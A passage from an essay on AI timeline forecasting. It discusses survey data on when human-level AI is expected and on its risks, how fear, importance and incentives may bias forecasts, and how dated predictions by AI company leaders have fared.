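Forecast dates can also move without a matching change in hopes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI came 13 years closer, but median views of its consequences did not shift. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, without a matching rise in the probability of an extremely good one. If new enthusiasm had brought the dates forward, forecasts of good outcomes should have risen too. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys is a simpler explanation.

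Researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher probabilities of disaster. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it, and the survey results are consistent with both. Those who had thought more about the risks aren't necessarily right, since they may have read mostly the same few authors.

The risk estimates are not very stable. One group of respondents gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance that the same outcome would result from people's inability to control AI. The second question covers only one of the ways the first outcome could happen, so its answer should have been no higher. Timeline estimates are also unsteady, which makes a link between fear and timelines hard to measure.

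Researchers who had gone to university in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other researchers did. They may have been keener on AI, but they may also have worked in different specialties or read the question differently.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a smaller survey in which 111 AI experts said when they would *prefer* AGI to be developed, which is close to asking them directly what they want. The experts fell into two camps, and those least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. The experts also rated their agreement with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", but their ratings are a poor substitute for timelines because they reflect how much a person worries about distant problems as well as how distant they think AGI is. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 might disagree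 with the statement because preparing for AGI will take decades.

### People who fear AI and expect it soon

Some of the earliest forecast dates come from people who think AI could be disastrous. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, for example, tended to expect HLMI early but also saw a serious risk of an extremely bad outcome. If people simply expected what they wanted, those who feared AI most should have given the latest dates.

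One explanation is that expecting human-level AI soon makes people more afraid of it. Someone who thinks it is five years away has more reason to worry that nobody will have made it safe in time than someone who expects it in a century. Selection would produce the same pattern, because a person who fears AI but expects it in 2150 has little reason to fill in a survey about next year's benchmarks.

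Another possibility is that people who think a technology is important expect it sooner, whether or not they welcome it. They follow news about it, remember breakthroughs, and may pay less attention to dull obstacles. This fits the public surveys. Swedes who expected one large effect of AI early tended to expect others early, both good and bad, and Germans who thought AI scenarios were more likely saw both more benefit and more risk in them.

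The people around a forecaster may strengthen the effect. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, point out that people come to believe claims they hear repeatedly. Headlines about extinction could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and company advertising could make it seem safer. Similarly, a forecaster whose colleagues all expect AGI by 2030 could come to believe that date because they hear it often. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest experiments on such biases but do not measure them.

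Researchers could separate the influence of importance from that of desirability with the kind of answers Grace and colleagues collected. Let *g* be the probability a person gives to an extremely good outcome and *b* the probability of an extremely bad one. Then

stakes = *g* + *b*

balance = *g* − *b*

| | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Stakes | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 40% | 5% | 45 | +35 |
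| David | 5% | 40% | 45 | −35 |
| Emil | 5% | 5% | 10 | 0 |

If desirability drives the dates, Clara should give the earliest date for HLMI, Emil a later one and David the latest. If importance drives them, Clara and David should give similar early dates and Emil a later one. Both could affect the dates, and a statistical model that includes stakes and balance together would estimate the size of each effect. Of the 2,778 people who took the 2023 survey, 1,714 answered the question about HLMI dates and 2,704 answered the one about outcomes, so at least 1,640 answered both.

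Even a clear result would not show whether David expects HLMI soon because he finds it important or finds it important because he expects it soon. To find out, an experimenter would have to change how important people think AI is without giving them any evidence about its pace.

### What forecasters gain from their dates

Most people who forecast AI in public gain from a particular answer. A developer who says powerful AI is near may attract investors, customers and staff. A critic who says it is far off may win readers and a reputation for good sense, and will be embarrassed if it arrives early. An AI safety advocate who says the danger is close gives donors and governments a reason to act now.

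These incentives can also be reversed. A developer worried about regulation might prefer to present AI as ordinary software. A safety advocate who predicts too early a year loses credibility when that year passes. A critic of AI companies may want to stress the harm their products can already do, which is easier if the products are powerful. Researchers in the 1970s may have had reason to sound cautious to protect their funding.

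Nearly any forecast could serve some interest of the forecaster, so pointing out a self-interested motive does little to show that the forecast is wrong, and it can't show that the forecaster is insincere. People tend to join organisations whose views they already share, so a safety researcher may have taken the job because they already expected advanced AI soon.

Better evidence would come from cases where a person's incentive changes but their knowledge does not. Researchers could compare company employees' named and anonymous forecasts, or a founder's forecasts before and after selling the company. If the founder predicted later dates after the sale, self-interest would be a plausible explanation, provided the technology had not disappointed everyone in the meantime. Tichy's comparison of business and academic experts is a weaker test because the two groups differ in what they know as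 well as in what they earn.

### Dated forecasts by AI company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have advantages as forecasters because they know about unreleased systems and can direct money towards a goal. Robot makers have the same advantages but still missed many of their targets. The record of AI leaders is more mixed, at least among their best-known forecasts.

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. There is no agreed test for this, but by most interpretations he was too early. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, could complete only half of the tasks that take a skilled person a little over five hours.

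Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. He did not specify whose code he meant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If that share was below 90%, the first forecast was at least eight months too early even for his own company, which probably relies on AI more than most. But the same document puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025, so he was right that it would rise very fast.

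In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and warned that the company might fail. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

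*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this does not contradict the definition. But the verdict depends on how much help is acceptable, and OpenAI both set the goal and measured the result. Kurzweil and Brooks both graded their own forecasts more kindly than a strict judge would have. OpenAI's claim would be more convincing if an outside evaluator had reached the same verdict using a definition fixed in advance.

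These three forecasts are well known partly because they were bold, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI leaders are right. Two gave dates that were too early, and the third came true on time by the company's own count. We would expect this record from hopeful forecasters, from salespeople, or from people who correctly saw that progress would be fast but misjudged the details.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given probabilities instead. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year and the event happens during 2028, his two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, the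 second forecast will score 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.
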